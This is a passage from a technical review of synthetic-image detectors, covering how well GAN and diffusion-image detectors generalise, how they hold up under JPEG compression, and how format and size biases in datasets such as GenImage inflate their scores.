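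NPR was trained on ProGAN images of cars, cats, chairs and horses, with matching real photographs. It averaged 92.5 per cent accuracy on seven GANs and a set of face swaps from Wang's collection, and 93.2 per cent on nine further GANs. The first average may be a little high, because the published detector subtracts the pixel of the block that gave the best accuracy on the same test images. Subtracting a different pixel gave between 87.5 and 91.4 per cent.

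### Features learned for another task

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) proposes UnivFD, a detector that learns very little about fakes. It relies on CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions, and leaves CLIP's weights frozen. CLIP turns each image into 768 numbers. The simpler version of UnivFD compares a new image's numbers with those of Wang's 720,000 training images and copies the label of the closest one. The other version trains a single linear layer, which amounts to one weight per number.

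With the linear layer, accuracy averaged about 95 per cent on GANs. Freezing CLIP was essential. When Ojha and colleagues retrained the whole CLIP network on the same ProGAN images, average accuracy over all 19 test sets was 60.6 per cent, against 81.4 per cent for the frozen version. The retrained network had enough capacity to fit ProGAN's particular marks very closely. Frozen networks trained only to name objects also did much worse than frozen CLIP.

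The table gives accuracy in per cent on unprocessed images from five GANs. None of the detectors trained on these GANs.

| Detector | Figures from | ProGAN subjects in training | StyleGAN | BigGAN | CycleGAN | StarGAN | GauGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's DCT method | Tan and colleagues | 4 | 74.5 | 88.7 | 75.5 | 99.5 | 69.2 |
| Wang's ResNet-50 | Wang and colleagues | 20 | 87.1 | 70.2 | 85.2 | 91.7 | 78.9 |
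| Wang's ResNet-50 | Tan and colleagues | 4 | 63.8 | 52.9 | 72.7 | 63.8 | 63.9 |
| NPR | Tan and colleagues | 4 | 96.3 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 86.6 |
| UnivFD, linear layer | Ojha and colleagues | 20 | 82.0 | 94.5 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 99.5 |
| UnivFD, linear layer | Tan and colleagues | 4 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 91.4 | 89.9 |

As with the splice locators, the training data can matter as much as the design. NPR beats a ResNet-50 trained on four subjects by about 30 percentage points on average, but beats one trained on 20 subjects by only 10. It also beats UnivFD trained on four subjects but narrowly loses to UnivFD trained on 20. These scores are outdated, since all five GANs come from 2019 or earlier.

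The test images may also be flawed. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) note in *Fake or JPEG?* that most of the real photographs in Wang's collection had previously been saved as JPEGs, while the fakes had not, so a detector could score well partly by recognising earlier compression.

### Why training on one GAN works for others

The simplest explanation is that nearly all GANs alternate upsampling with convolution, so they leave related marks in their images. In Zhang's results on StarGAN and GauGAN, a classifier succeeded or failed depending on whether the generators' components matched.

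The peaks can't be the whole explanation, however. When Wang and colleagues averaged the spectra of 2,000 images from each generator, ProGAN and BigGAN showed relatively few peaks. A network trained on ProGAN images is therefore unlikely to have learned to rely on strong peaks alone, yet it transferred better than the classifiers built around spectra.

Another of Wang's experiments separates the effect of the generator's structure from that of its training. The team fitted a new network with ProGAN's structure to reproduce each of 44,000 real photographs. A detector trained to tell the photographs from the reconstructions scored an AP of 1 on StarGAN, so structure alone can leave marks that transfer to another GAN. But it scored only 0.523 on StyleGAN and 0.620 on ProGAN itself. Most of what the standard detector picks up in those images must therefore come from the GAN's training, and nobody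 has derived those marks as cleanly as the ones left by upsampling.

A detector can also fail on images from the GAN it was trained on when their subject changes. Lu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards the Detection of AI-Synthesized Human Face Images*, tested published detectors on faces at 256 by 256 pixels. Wang's detector, which was trained on ProGAN images, had an AUC of 0.783 on ProGAN faces. UnivFD had an AUC of 0.964 on ProGAN faces but 0.732 on StyleGAN2 faces. The average spectra of the GAN faces showed no grid of peaks. Lu and Ebrahimi had shrunk the larger images to 256 by 256 pixels, which may have removed some of the evidence.

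### Why diffusion models are harder

Ricker and colleagues compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all trained on the same bedroom photographs so that subject matter could not explain any difference. Wang's detector had an average AUC of 0.974 on the GANs and 0.786 on the diffusion models. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, it detected 74.3 per cent of the GAN images and 9.0 per cent of the diffusion images.

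Ojha and colleagues found that Wang's detector labels almost everything real when the fakes come from a latent diffusion model, which works on a compact version of the image. It labelled 99.6 per cent of real photographs correctly but only 3.05 per cent of the fakes. They attribute this to training on ProGAN, which teaches the network to recognise ProGAN's marks but very little about photographs, so "real" becomes the category for anything without those marks. Even the best threshold for that test set gave only 63 per cent accuracy.

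This failure is also some evidence that Wang's detector was not relying mainly on differences in file format. The real images had been JPEGs and the diffusion images never had, so a detector that relied mainly on missing compression traces should have flagged the diffusion images.

Diffusion models also leave marks of their own. Ricker and colleagues retrained the same network on each diffusion model's images, and it recognised that model's images almost perfectly. They found that diffusion models produce too little fine detail, which they attribute to a training objective that favours how a picture looks over exact high frequencies. Their detectors trained on diffusion images also worked on GAN images, but the reverse was not true. However, when Ojha and colleagues trained a network on latent diffusion images, its average precision on GAN images was only 0.602. Ricker's test used only bedroom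 images, so the easier transfer there may depend on keeping the subject fixed.

UnivFD and NPR lost less accuracy. UnivFD averaged about 82 per cent on diffusion models and DALL-E mini (which generates an image piece by piece), against 53 to 58 per cent for versions of Wang's detector. But its accuracy on one latent diffusion model dropped from 94.2 to 73.8 per cent when the images were made with guidance, a common setting that makes them follow the prompt more closely. NPR averaged 95 per cent on two existing collections of diffusion images and 80.1 per cent on a third that Tan and colleagues assembled, which included pictures from the commercial generator Midjourney. The theory behind NPR predicts some transfer to diffusion models, since many of them also upsample.

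### What later work changed

Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, measured the spectra of recent text-to-image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and DALL-E 3, and found clear peaks in all of them, often at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels. This contradicts the common account, repeated in *From Detection to Localization* (2026), that GANs produce strong spectral peaks and diffusion models weak ones or none. That account rests largely on older models, so the 2025 measurements should carry more weight.

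Mandelli and colleagues then tested whether detectors use the peaks. They removed the peaks from each fake's spectrum and turned the result back into an image. Of seven published detectors, five had caught at least 80 per cent of the untouched fakes on average. Removing peaks with an eight-pixel period cut one detector's detection rate by 45 per cent, but changed the others' by between −11 and +2 per cent. Removing the 16-pixel set, which includes more frequencies, cut the rate of one of those others by 26 per cent. As a check, they built a detector that only adds up the strength at the expected peaks. It caught about three quarters of the fakes, and removing the peaks eliminated most of those detections.

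That experiment used only uncompressed images, none of them from the older GANs. Still, together with Wang's spectra, it is strong evidence that the peaks are real and useful, but that neural detectors mostly don't need them. It is less clear what those detectors use instead. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that a detector of upsampling cues may recognise one production pipeline more reliably than synthetic images in general. In *Look Closer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise caution that relations between neighbouring pixels are not a universal signature, because photographs have them too and compression and resizing alter them.

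Scores on the old tests have kept rising. The detector in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026), trained only on ProGAN, averaged 97.3 per cent on UnivFD's benchmark. In the *Look Closer* study, detectors that classify small patches and average the results scored 88.4 to 93.4 per cent on 16 test sets after training on ProGAN, though the team used test images to choose some of the saved model versions. *Fleet* (2026) describes Wang's ProGAN-based collection as too simple for modern generators. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) took detectors with reported accuracies above 95 per cent and tested them on a new benchmark of 25 generators, where they had serious difficulty.

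## How much accuracy do GAN detectors lose under JPEG compression?

Most scores in the previous section are for images that were not compressed after generation. Under compression, some detectors lose almost no accuracy, while others do no better than guessing. Tables published in 2026 show average accuracy across seven sets of GAN images falling by 2 to 30 percentage points, depending on the detector. The JPEG quality in those tests was probably high.

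### What JPEG does to an upsampling trace

Upsampling can leave a fine alternation between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a generator paints a plain grey wall on which the columns of pixels alternate between 99 and 101 instead of staying at 100. In an 8 by 8 block, this ripple produces just four DCT coefficients apart from the block average, at the horizontal frequencies u = 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their magnitude is

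|S(u, 0)| = √2 / cos(uπ/16)

The largest, at the highest frequency, is 7.25. The table shows how the Independent JPEG Group's encoder affects each one at three fairly high quality settings.

| Horizontal frequency | Original coefficient | After QF 95 | After QF 90 | After QF 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7.25 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

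At QF 95, most of the ripple survives. At QF 90, it becomes distorted and stronger because 7.25 rounds up to a full step of 12. At QF 85, all four coefficients round to zero and the wall becomes flat. The trace in a real GAN image is usually fainter than this, so flat areas may lose it at higher QFs.

In textured areas, by contrast, the GAN's trace adds a little to coefficients that are already large, so the sum seldom rounds to zero, and the trace sometimes pushes it to the next quantization step. Over thousands of blocks, this can leave a weak statistical pattern that a network trained on compressed images may still detect.

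JPEG also adds patterns to real photographs. Its block edges repeat every eight pixels, which can put peaks in the spectrum at the same frequencies as the peaks from upsampling. JPEG also stores colour at half resolution by default, so the decoder upsamples the colour in most photographs. Compression can therefore weaken the signs of upsampling in a fake and create similar signs in a real photograph.

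In *RGGID*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran CycleGAN images and real photographs through small filters, each tuned to a different pattern in a few neighbouring pixels, and trained a separate classifier on each filter's output. The filters for fine detail separated real from fake best on unprocessed images, but those for medium and coarse detail worked best after JPEG compression at QF 85.

A detector that already relies on broader features should therefore lose less accuracy. The usual example is UnivFD, which classifies images using features from the frozen CLIP network. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, argue that CLIP-based detectors depend more on image content, while NPR and similar methods depend on local pixel traces that compression removes. This fits the filter experiment, but comparing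 whole detectors can't show which of CLIP's features the detectors rely on, and some of those may describe texture rather than content.

### When accuracy falls but the ranking holds

Compression can lower a detector's scores without changing their ranking. For example, if the scores of two fakes fall from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.3 while two real photographs stay at 0.2 and 0.1, the AUC remains 1, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 100 to 50 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would restore accuracy to 100 per cent.

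When JPEG compression lowers a detector's accuracy but not its AUC or AP, its scores still separate real from generated images, and the threshold is in the wrong place. Changing the threshold won't fully fix the problem if AUC or AP also falls, because the scores then separate the images less well.

A picture desk could measure the right threshold for each JPEG quality on compressed images of known origin. It could then choose the threshold for a file using the quantisation table from the last save, which every JPEG contains. But this table doesn't record earlier saves. If a platform saves a fake at QF 70 and somebody saves it again at QF 95, the file has the table for QF 95, and the threshold for that quality will probably be too high.

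### Experiments from 2018 to 2022

Francesco Marra and colleagues published one of the early tests in 2018, in *Detection of GAN-generated Fake Images over Social Networks*. They compared eight detectors on CycleGAN images after compression like Twitter's. Zhu and colleagues reprint the results beside scores for unprocessed images. Accuracy fell from 94.5 to 89.0 per cent for XceptionNet and from 89.2 to 88.5 per cent for DenseNet, both large general-purpose networks. A much smaller network, designed in 2017 to imitate hand-made tests of fine image noise, fell from 95.1 per cent, the highest of the three, to 82.6 per cent, the lowest.

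Wang's ResNet-50, which came next, was trained on images with random blur and compression. This training had helped it detect unprocessed images from other GANs. In *On the Robustness and Generalizability of Face Synthesis Detection Methods* (2021), Sabel and Johansson noted that it also made the detector robust to blur and compression, even on images from unfamiliar generators. In the same year, Diego Gragnaniello and colleagues reviewed published detectors in *Are GAN Generated Images Easy to Detect?*, paying particular attention to images uploaded to social networks.

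Sabel and Johansson ran their own tests on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from ProGAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, with real faces from two collections. They compressed each test image at a random quality between 10 and 75, a much harsher range than most later studies use. Without compression, all three of their detectors were nearly perfect. After it, the results were very different:

- A network designed to learn the "fingerprint" of each GAN stayed accurate, even when it had trained only on unprocessed images.
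- XceptionNet lost a great deal of accuracy, but its AUC stayed fairly high, as in the example above.
- ForensicTransfer, which examines a version of the image with the coarse content filtered out, lost both accuracy and AUC.

The fingerprint network shows that a detector of generator traces can still work after compression. But each detector was tested on images from the same GAN and the same collection of real faces that it had trained on. Recognising a known GAN after compression is much easier than recognising a new one.

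Zhu and colleagues tested their detector on new subjects from the same generator, CycleGAN. They divided the images into ten groups, such as horses and zebras or imitations of Monet, and tested the detector on each group after training it on the other nine. Its average accuracy was 99.0 per cent on unprocessed images. After compression, the best version scored 88.8 per cent at QF 95, 89.4 per cent at QF 85 and 87.1 per cent at QF 75. These figures are slightly too high, because the best version was chosen separately at each quality using the test results.

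Nearly all of the drop in average accuracy occurs with the first, light compression, and two of the ten groups account for most of that drop. At QF 95, the best version scored 67 per cent on apples and oranges and exactly 50 per cent on maps and satellite images. The average over the other eight groups fell more steadily, from 99.4 per cent without compression to 96.4, 94.3 and 91.6 per cent at the three qualities.

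Zhu and colleagues found that the two difficult groups contain more fine detail, which JPEG damages in both real and fake images. When they added a tenth of the apple and orange images to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose from 67 to 87 per cent at QF 95. So the loss from compression also depends on how well the training set covers the subject.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Look Closer* (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) has the fullest recent tables. They list ten detectors, one of them in two versions, and cover seven GAN sets and a collection of faces from the website Which Face Is Real. Zhang and colleagues added their own patch-based method, PWS, and copied the other detectors' scores from earlier work.

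The tables don't give the quality factor (QF). *PatchCraft* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the same detectors, except PWS, at QF 95. Each detector's average accuracy after compression in that paper is within 0.3 percentage points of the 2026 figure, and three averages are identical to two decimal places. The copied scores therefore probably show the effect of QF 95, at which most people would notice no change in the picture. PWS may have been tested at a different quality.

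The table below compares these accuracies, in per cent, with those for unprocessed images. The averages exclude ProGAN because all these detectors were trained on it. The unprocessed scores for Frank's method, Fusing, GramNet and UnivFD come from Zhong and colleagues.

| Detector | What it examines | Seven-set average, unprocessed | Seven-set average, JPEG | BigGAN, unprocessed | BigGAN, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
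| PWS | Small patches | 91.1 | 87.5 | 83.6 | 77.4 |
| UnivFD | CLIP features | 90.8 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 88.2 |
| GramNet | Texture across the image | 82.7 | 78.2 | 67.3 | 62.9 |
| Wang's ResNet-50 | Pixels | 86.2 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| PatchCraft | Contrast between rich and plain texture | 86.5 | 73.7 | 95.8 | 65.3 |
| DIRE | Errors when a diffusion model rebuilds the image | 74.9 | 72.5 | 70.1 | 67.9 |
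| Fusing | Patches and the whole image | 82.0 | 70.6 | 77.4 | 63.5 |
| Frank's DCT method | Spatial frequencies | 75.8 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 62.9 |
| LNP | Noise left after denoising | 84.9 | 54.7 | 77.8 | 51.7 |
| LGrad | Gradients from another network | 83.2 | 53.5 | 85.6 | 51.4 |

The second version of DIRE, trained on diffusion images, is missing from this table because it scored close to 50 per cent on GAN images even without compression.

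Compression changes the detectors' ranking most on BigGAN images. PatchCraft and UnivFD are almost level on unprocessed images, but under compression PatchCraft loses 31 points of accuracy and UnivFD only 7. Wang's ResNet-50 falls to 62 per cent, not far above guessing.

Reading broad features explains only part of the differences in the table. UnivFD does lose much less accuracy than LNP and LGrad, which discard most of the picture and keep its fine variations. But PWS looks at patches only 64 pixels wide and loses less than UnivFD on average, although the two may have been tested at different JPEG qualities. DIRE loses the least, partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Its accuracy on GauGAN rises from 67.8 to 77.8 per cent after compression. This could be due to a shift in the scores relative to the threshold, as with the splice locator PIM, whose F1 rose after uploading,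 or to a difference between test runs.

Small gaps in the table mean little, because the same detector can score quite differently in two studies even without compression. On unprocessed Which Face Is Real images, Wang's ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 91.7 per cent in *Look Closer* and 75.7 per cent in another 2026 study.

The average precisions show how much of each loss comes from the threshold. These figures are for StyleGAN2.

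| Detector | Accuracy, unprocessed | Accuracy, JPEG | AP, unprocessed | AP, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWS | 99.0% | 97.0% | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| PatchCraft | 89.6% | 82.7% | 0.977 | 0.910 |
| Wang's ResNet-50 | 86.9% | 71.3% | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| UnivFD | 75.0% | 69.4% | 0.979 | 0.947 |
| LNP | 94.6% | 58.3% | 0.997 | 0.876 |
| LGrad | 85.3% | 56.0% | 0.979 | 0.776 |

Wang's ResNet-50 loses nearly 16 points of accuracy, but it ranks fakes above photographs almost as well as before. Lower accuracy on these images is a poor measure of how much evidence compression removed. LNP's accuracy is close to guessing, but it still ranks most fakes above most photographs. UnivFD's threshold was badly placed even before compression, when its accuracy was 75 per cent despite an AP of 0.979.

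On BigGAN images, JPEG compression removes some of the evidence that detectors use. PatchCraft's average precision (AP) falls from 0.994 to 0.694 and LGrad's from 0.929 to 0.542, where random guessing would give about 0.5. UnivFD's AP only drops from 0.993 to 0.977. The AP of Wang's ResNet-50 rises slightly, from 0.860 to 0.884, although its accuracy falls by 9 points.

Two other studies from 2026 tested several JPEG qualities but published the results only as charts. In January, Wang, Lan and colleagues plotted the mean AP of three detectors at seven qualities from QF 90 down to QF 30. All three lost AP as compression increased, but the team's own detector, a version of CLIP with small trainable additions, stayed ahead of UnivFD and Wang's ResNet-50. Without compression, its average AP on seven GANs and a set of face swaps was 0.997, against 0.969 for UnivFD and 0.931 for the ResNet-50.

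The curves average results over 20 generators, but the study does not identify which of its 27 sets these were. Only seven of the 27 are GANs and one is the set of face swaps, so at least 12 of the 20 must be diffusion models. The curves therefore support the order of the three detectors in general, but not a figure for GANs alone. They also show only AP, which does not measure accuracy lost through a badly placed threshold.

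*RA-Det* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) tested four detectors at QF 95, 90 and 85. The RA-Det detector adds a small, learned disturbance to an image and measures how much a frozen network's representation of the image changes. The change tends to be larger for generated images. RA-Det had the highest accuracy and AP at all three qualities. NPR and FerretNet, which both compare neighbouring pixels, lost more under compression than UnivFD did.

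These charts also combine GANs with diffusion models. On unprocessed images from the seven sets in the first table, RA-Det averaged 93.9 per cent accuracy, UnivFD 89.5, NPR 87.1 and FerretNet 85.1. NPR started slightly below UnivFD, so a higher starting accuracy does not explain its larger loss under compression. QF 85 is a light setting, and the test did not measure accuracy on files saved at QF 70 or below.

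Resizing can reduce accuracy more than JPEG compression does. In the *Look Closer* tables, UnivFD's accuracy on BigGAN images was 73.0 per cent when their width and height were halved, compared with 88.2 per cent after JPEG compression. Wang's ResNet-50 scored 52.0 per cent on the resized images. BigGAN images are only 256 pixels wide, so halving them left 128 pixels.

### Does training on compressed images help?

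Training on degraded images helps a great deal when the images come from a generator the detector has seen in training. Sabel and Johansson retrained their three detectors on faces with random combinations of compression, noise, blur and resizing. XceptionNet recovered all the accuracy it had lost, and ForensicTransfer improved considerably but remained the weakest of the three. Zhu and colleagues also relied on such training for their scores of 87 to 89 per cent. They trained a separate version for each JPEG quality and tested it at that same quality, which is about the most favourable condition possible.

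The benefit does not reliably carry over to other generators. Zhong and colleagues trained PatchCraft on ProGAN images and photographs, and compressed one in ten at a JPEG quality between 70 and 100, a range that includes QF 95. After compression, PatchCraft classified 97.8 per cent of ProGAN images and matching photographs correctly. On StarGAN, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 to 60.2 per cent, and its AP from 1 to 0.703. A larger share of compressed images in training might have helped, but Zhong and colleagues did not test this.

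Wang's ResNet-50 has a milder form of the problem. On compressed images, its accuracy is 99.96 per cent for ProGAN, the generator it was trained on, but 71.3 per cent for StyleGAN2. Its average precision (AP) on StyleGAN2 is still 0.981, which means it can separate compressed fakes from photographs, but the threshold it used for ProGAN doesn't suit StyleGAN2. A detector's accuracy on compressed images from its training generator is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on images from other generators.

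Training on compressed images may also reduce accuracy on clean ones. Sabel and Johansson found almost no loss for familiar generators, with every detector remaining nearly perfect on unprocessed faces. When both the GAN and the real faces were new, the effect depended on the detector. The table gives average AUCs over 12 such tests, all on unprocessed images.

| Detector | Trained on unprocessed images | Trained on processed images |
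|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint network | 0.503 | 0.499 |
| XceptionNet | 0.476 | 0.525 |
| ForensicTransfer | 0.631 | 0.468 |

Most of these averages are close to chance because the detectors did very well on some sources and ranked images from others almost backwards. After training on unprocessed StyleGAN faces, ForensicTransfer classified StyleGAN2 faces and a new collection of real ones with 99.4 per cent accuracy, but this fell to 76.3 per cent when it was trained on processed faces. ForensicTransfer uses only fine detail, so it has little else to rely on when processing makes that detail unreliable in the training images. Wang's ResNet-50 also uses coarser traces, and it did better on clean images after similar training. Sabel and Johansson's training also included noise, blur and resizing, so compression alone may reduce accuracy less than this.

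Detectors can stay accurate at JPEG qualities absent from their training. Sabel and Johansson gradually increased the compression of StyleGAN2 faces beyond the strongest setting they had used before. The fingerprint network stayed accurate whether or not it had trained on processed images, and XceptionNet also did well if it had. RA-Det trained without added JPEG compression, yet it outperformed the other detectors at every quality in its test, where most of the generators were also new to it. In both tests, the detector's design seems to matter more than the range of qualities in its training set.

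## Do robustness tests measure the fakes or the file format?

Researchers usually treat a drop in a detector's accuracy after JPEG compression as a measure of how much evidence of generation the compression destroyed, which assumes the detector was relying on that evidence. If the real images in its training set were JPEGs and the fakes were not, it may have learned to recognise JPEGs instead. If so, it will label a compressed fake as real because the fake is now a JPEG.

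This flaw, format bias, is older than the current generators. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) traces it to 2013, when researchers noticed that the forged and untouched pictures in a tampering dataset had different JPEG qualities.

The best-studied case is GenImage, a collection of about 1.3 million real photographs and as many fakes. The photographs come from ImageNet, a large set of labelled web pictures, and are JPEGs, mostly at quality factor 96. The fakes come from seven diffusion models and one GAN, BigGAN, and are saved as PNGs, a lossless format that adds no compression traces. Researchers normally train a detector on one generator's fakes and test it on all eight generators. Since the photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs in every test set, a detector could do well on all of them by recognising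 JPEGs.

Grommelt and colleagues found the same pattern in all six datasets they examined, including those used for Wang's ResNet-50, UnivFD and DIRE. The photographs in Wang's dataset are stored as PNGs but still contain the rounding from earlier JPEG saves.

### Compressing fakes, then compressing photographs

Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet-50 detectors on the unmodified GenImage dataset, then tested them on JPEG-compressed images. At quality factor 95, accuracy averaged 53.9 per cent across all combinations of training and test generator. The detectors still labelled almost every photograph correctly, so they must have caught only about 8 per cent of the fakes.

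This result has two possible explanations. The detectors may have learned to classify JPEGs as real, or compression may have erased the generators' traces. Either would make compressed fakes look real, so testing on compressed fakes alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

Photographs contain no generator traces to erase, so the team tested the detector trained on Midjourney images on portraits from FFHQ, a collection of real faces stored as PNGs.

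| Version of the photographs | Correctly labelled real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| QF 95 | 94.84% |
| QF 90 | 98.93% |
| QF 80 | 99.95% |
| QF 70 | 99.99% |
| QF 60 | 100% |

Compressing real images reduced false positives from about 20 per cent to 5 per cent at QF 95 and to zero at QF 60. Real images contain no evidence of generation to erase, so compression by itself pushes this detector towards "real".

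The experiment does not show how much of the failure on fakes came from format and how much from lost traces, but a retraining experiment gives a rough idea. The team kept only photographs saved at QF 96, compressed an equal number of fakes at QF 96, and trained new detectors on both.

| Test images | Trained on GenImage as supplied | Trained on matched formats |
|---|---|---|
| QF 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
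| QF 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| QF 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

Matching the formats added 13 points at QF 95, so a good part of the failure under light compression came from the format mismatch. At QF 60 it added only 4.5 points and the detectors were still not far above guessing, so heavy compression does seem to remove evidence that a ResNet-50 needs.

Format bias may also explain some of the losses described in the previous section, such as the near-collapse of LNP and LGrad under light compression. Those two detectors may instead be fragile because they rely on fine detail.

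### Why the standard test misses this

A standard robustness test compresses the real and fake images equally. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) show in *BIAS-ID* what this can hide. They trained three copies of a CLIP-based detector on 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX. They compressed both classes at random JPEG qualities for the first copy, only the photographs at quality factor (QF) 80 for the second, and only the fakes at QF 80 for the third.

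The two mismatched copies look similar in the standard test because both lose accuracy when every image is compressed. But a picture desk would see opposite errors, because one copy labels fakes as real and the other labels photographs as fake.

Ricker and colleagues therefore look at the scores themselves. If C(x) is the detector's score for image x, and T(x) is the compressed image, the score shift is

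Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x)

To measure how far compression biases the detector towards one class, the team adds the shift in the average fake's score to the shift in the average photograph's score. Suppose compression moves the average fake from 0.9 to 0.6 and the average photograph from 0.1 to 0.4. The shifts of −0.3 and +0.3 cancel, so the detector separates the two classes less well but does not favour either. If the fakes move from 0.9 to 0.3 and the photographs from 0.4 to 0.1, the shifts add up to −0.9, a strong bias towards "real". The team averages the absolute value of this sum over several JPEG qualities, which gives a measure between 0 and 2. It was 0.05 for the copy trained on random qualities, 1.06 for the one trained on compressed photographs, and 0.88 for the one trained on compressed fakes.

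Another solution is to vary the formats of the photographs and the fakes separately, for example by testing JPEG photographs against unprocessed fakes and then the other way round. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) did this and found that most trained detectors' results varied widely between pairings, in directions that differed by detector. Even its own method had trouble with WebP, another lossy format. Saving as WebP raised the scores of photographs by about one standard deviation and hardly changed those of fakes. A correction measured on photographs alone removed most of this rise, but the scores of WebP fakes then dropped by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations.

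### Image size is a clue too

Each generator's fakes in GenImage also have a fixed size. Images from BigGAN are 128 pixels wide, those from GLIDE and two other generators are 256, those from Stable Diffusion and Wukong are 512, and those from Midjourney are 1,024. The real photographs vary in size, but many are around 450 pixels wide.

The ResNet-50 detector resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels. A typical photograph shrinks by half, while a GLIDE image hardly shrinks, so the detector can use the marks left by resizing to tell real images from fake ones. Cropping instead doesn't fully solve this, because objects in a larger picture fill more of the crop.

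To test for this bias, Grommelt and colleagues ran the format-matched detectors on photographs of many sizes. The detector trained on BigGAN was right about most photographs, except those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels. The one trained on Midjourney did worse on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend with size, as expected when the fakes and most of the photographs are about the same size. Some size ranges contained very few photographs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

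The team then corrected for format and size together. They used only photographs at QF 96 with sides of roughly 450 to 550 pixels, took fakes from the three generators that make 512-pixel images, and balanced the number of real and fake images of each subject. This left about a quarter as many training images, but average accuracy across GenImage's generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 per cent for ResNet-50, and from 74.1 to 85.8 per cent for Swin-T, a transformer.

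The gain is surprising, because the uncorrected detectors could use the format clue in every test set and still did worse. One possible reason is that the corrected detectors had to learn traces that more generators share. Grommelt and colleagues also suggest that diffusion models trained on JPEGs imitate compression traces. If so, an uncorrected detector may have learned to tell genuine JPEG traces from one generator's imitation of them, which would not transfer well to other generators.

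Accuracy fell slightly on test sets whose fakes were the same size as those used in training. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, for example, lost about 7 points on Wukong. Both generators make 512-pixel images, so their shared size had probably inflated the earlier score. Because the experiment changed format, size and subject balance together, it doesn't show how much each contributed to the overall gain. It also left other differences in place, including the generators' training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a different collection of web images, so a detector might still be separating LAION's style from ImageNet's.

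### Matching the formats

The simplest remedy is to save the real and fake images the same way. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compresses all of GenImage's fakes at JPEG quality factor 96 before testing and describes this as established practice. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) processes every image with the same software and quantisation tables.

This equalises only the last save. A photograph that was already a JPEG has now been compressed twice and the fake only once, which can itself leave a difference between them. According to Grommelt and colleagues, random compression during training has the same weakness, because it makes the two classes overlap more without making them equal.

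*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026), by contrast, reports evidence against a simple format shortcut. Its main experiments used JPEG photographs and PNG fakes, so as a check its detector was retrained entirely on PNGs and tested on PNG images and on JPEG versions at quality factors 95 and 75. Accuracy stayed high on all three, which is good evidence provided the PNG photographs had never been JPEGs.

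The problem persists in a test set described in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (September 2026), which contains FFHQ photographs and StyleGAN faces. All the photographs checked share one quantisation table and all the fakes share another, so a program could separate them from the file header alone. One detector reached an AUC of 0.996 on this set, but the paper acknowledges that how much of that score reflects compression history is unknown.

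### Detectors that never train on fakes

Training-free detectors score images using a network built for another purpose. Because they don't train on labelled fakes, they can't learn a file-format shortcut from them. Their test results can still mislead if the real and fake test images differ in format.

*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector built on a lossless image compressor trained only on real pictures. The compressor predicts the probability of each possible pixel value from a smaller version of the image. The score is the number of bits needed to store the actual pixels minus the number expected from those probabilities. For example, if one value has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the expected number is 0.47 bits. If the less likely value occurs, storing it takes 3.32 bits, a gap of 2.85. Over a whole photograph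 these gaps should average out, while a generated image should keep taking more bits than expected.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, audited two other scores in June 2026:

- The reconstruction score passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses it to a compact representation and expands it again. It then measures how different the result looks, using features from an image-recognition network. Generated images should come back closer to the original.
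- The perturbation score adds a little random noise to the image and measures how much its features change in DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. Photographs should change less.

In the audit, Zhou and Wang tested 1,500 GenImage pictures (800 photographs and 100 fakes from each of seven generators) at QF 70 and QF 50. They then saved every image at QF 95 and repeated the test. The table gives AUCs. AlexNet and VGG are the two recognition networks they tried for the reconstruction score.

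| Score | Starting files | Before QF 70 or 50 | QF 70 | QF 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, AlexNet, resized to 512 pixels | As supplied | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| Reconstruction, AlexNet, resized to 512 pixels | All at QF 95 | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
| Reconstruction, AlexNet, not resized | As supplied | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| Reconstruction, VGG, resized to 512 pixels | As supplied | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
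| Reconstruction, VGG, resized to 512 pixels | All at QF 95 | 0.835 | 0.790 | 0.775 |
| Perturbation | As supplied | 0.692 | 0.673 | 0.677 |
| Perturbation | All at QF 95 | 0.682 | 0.673 | 0.675 |

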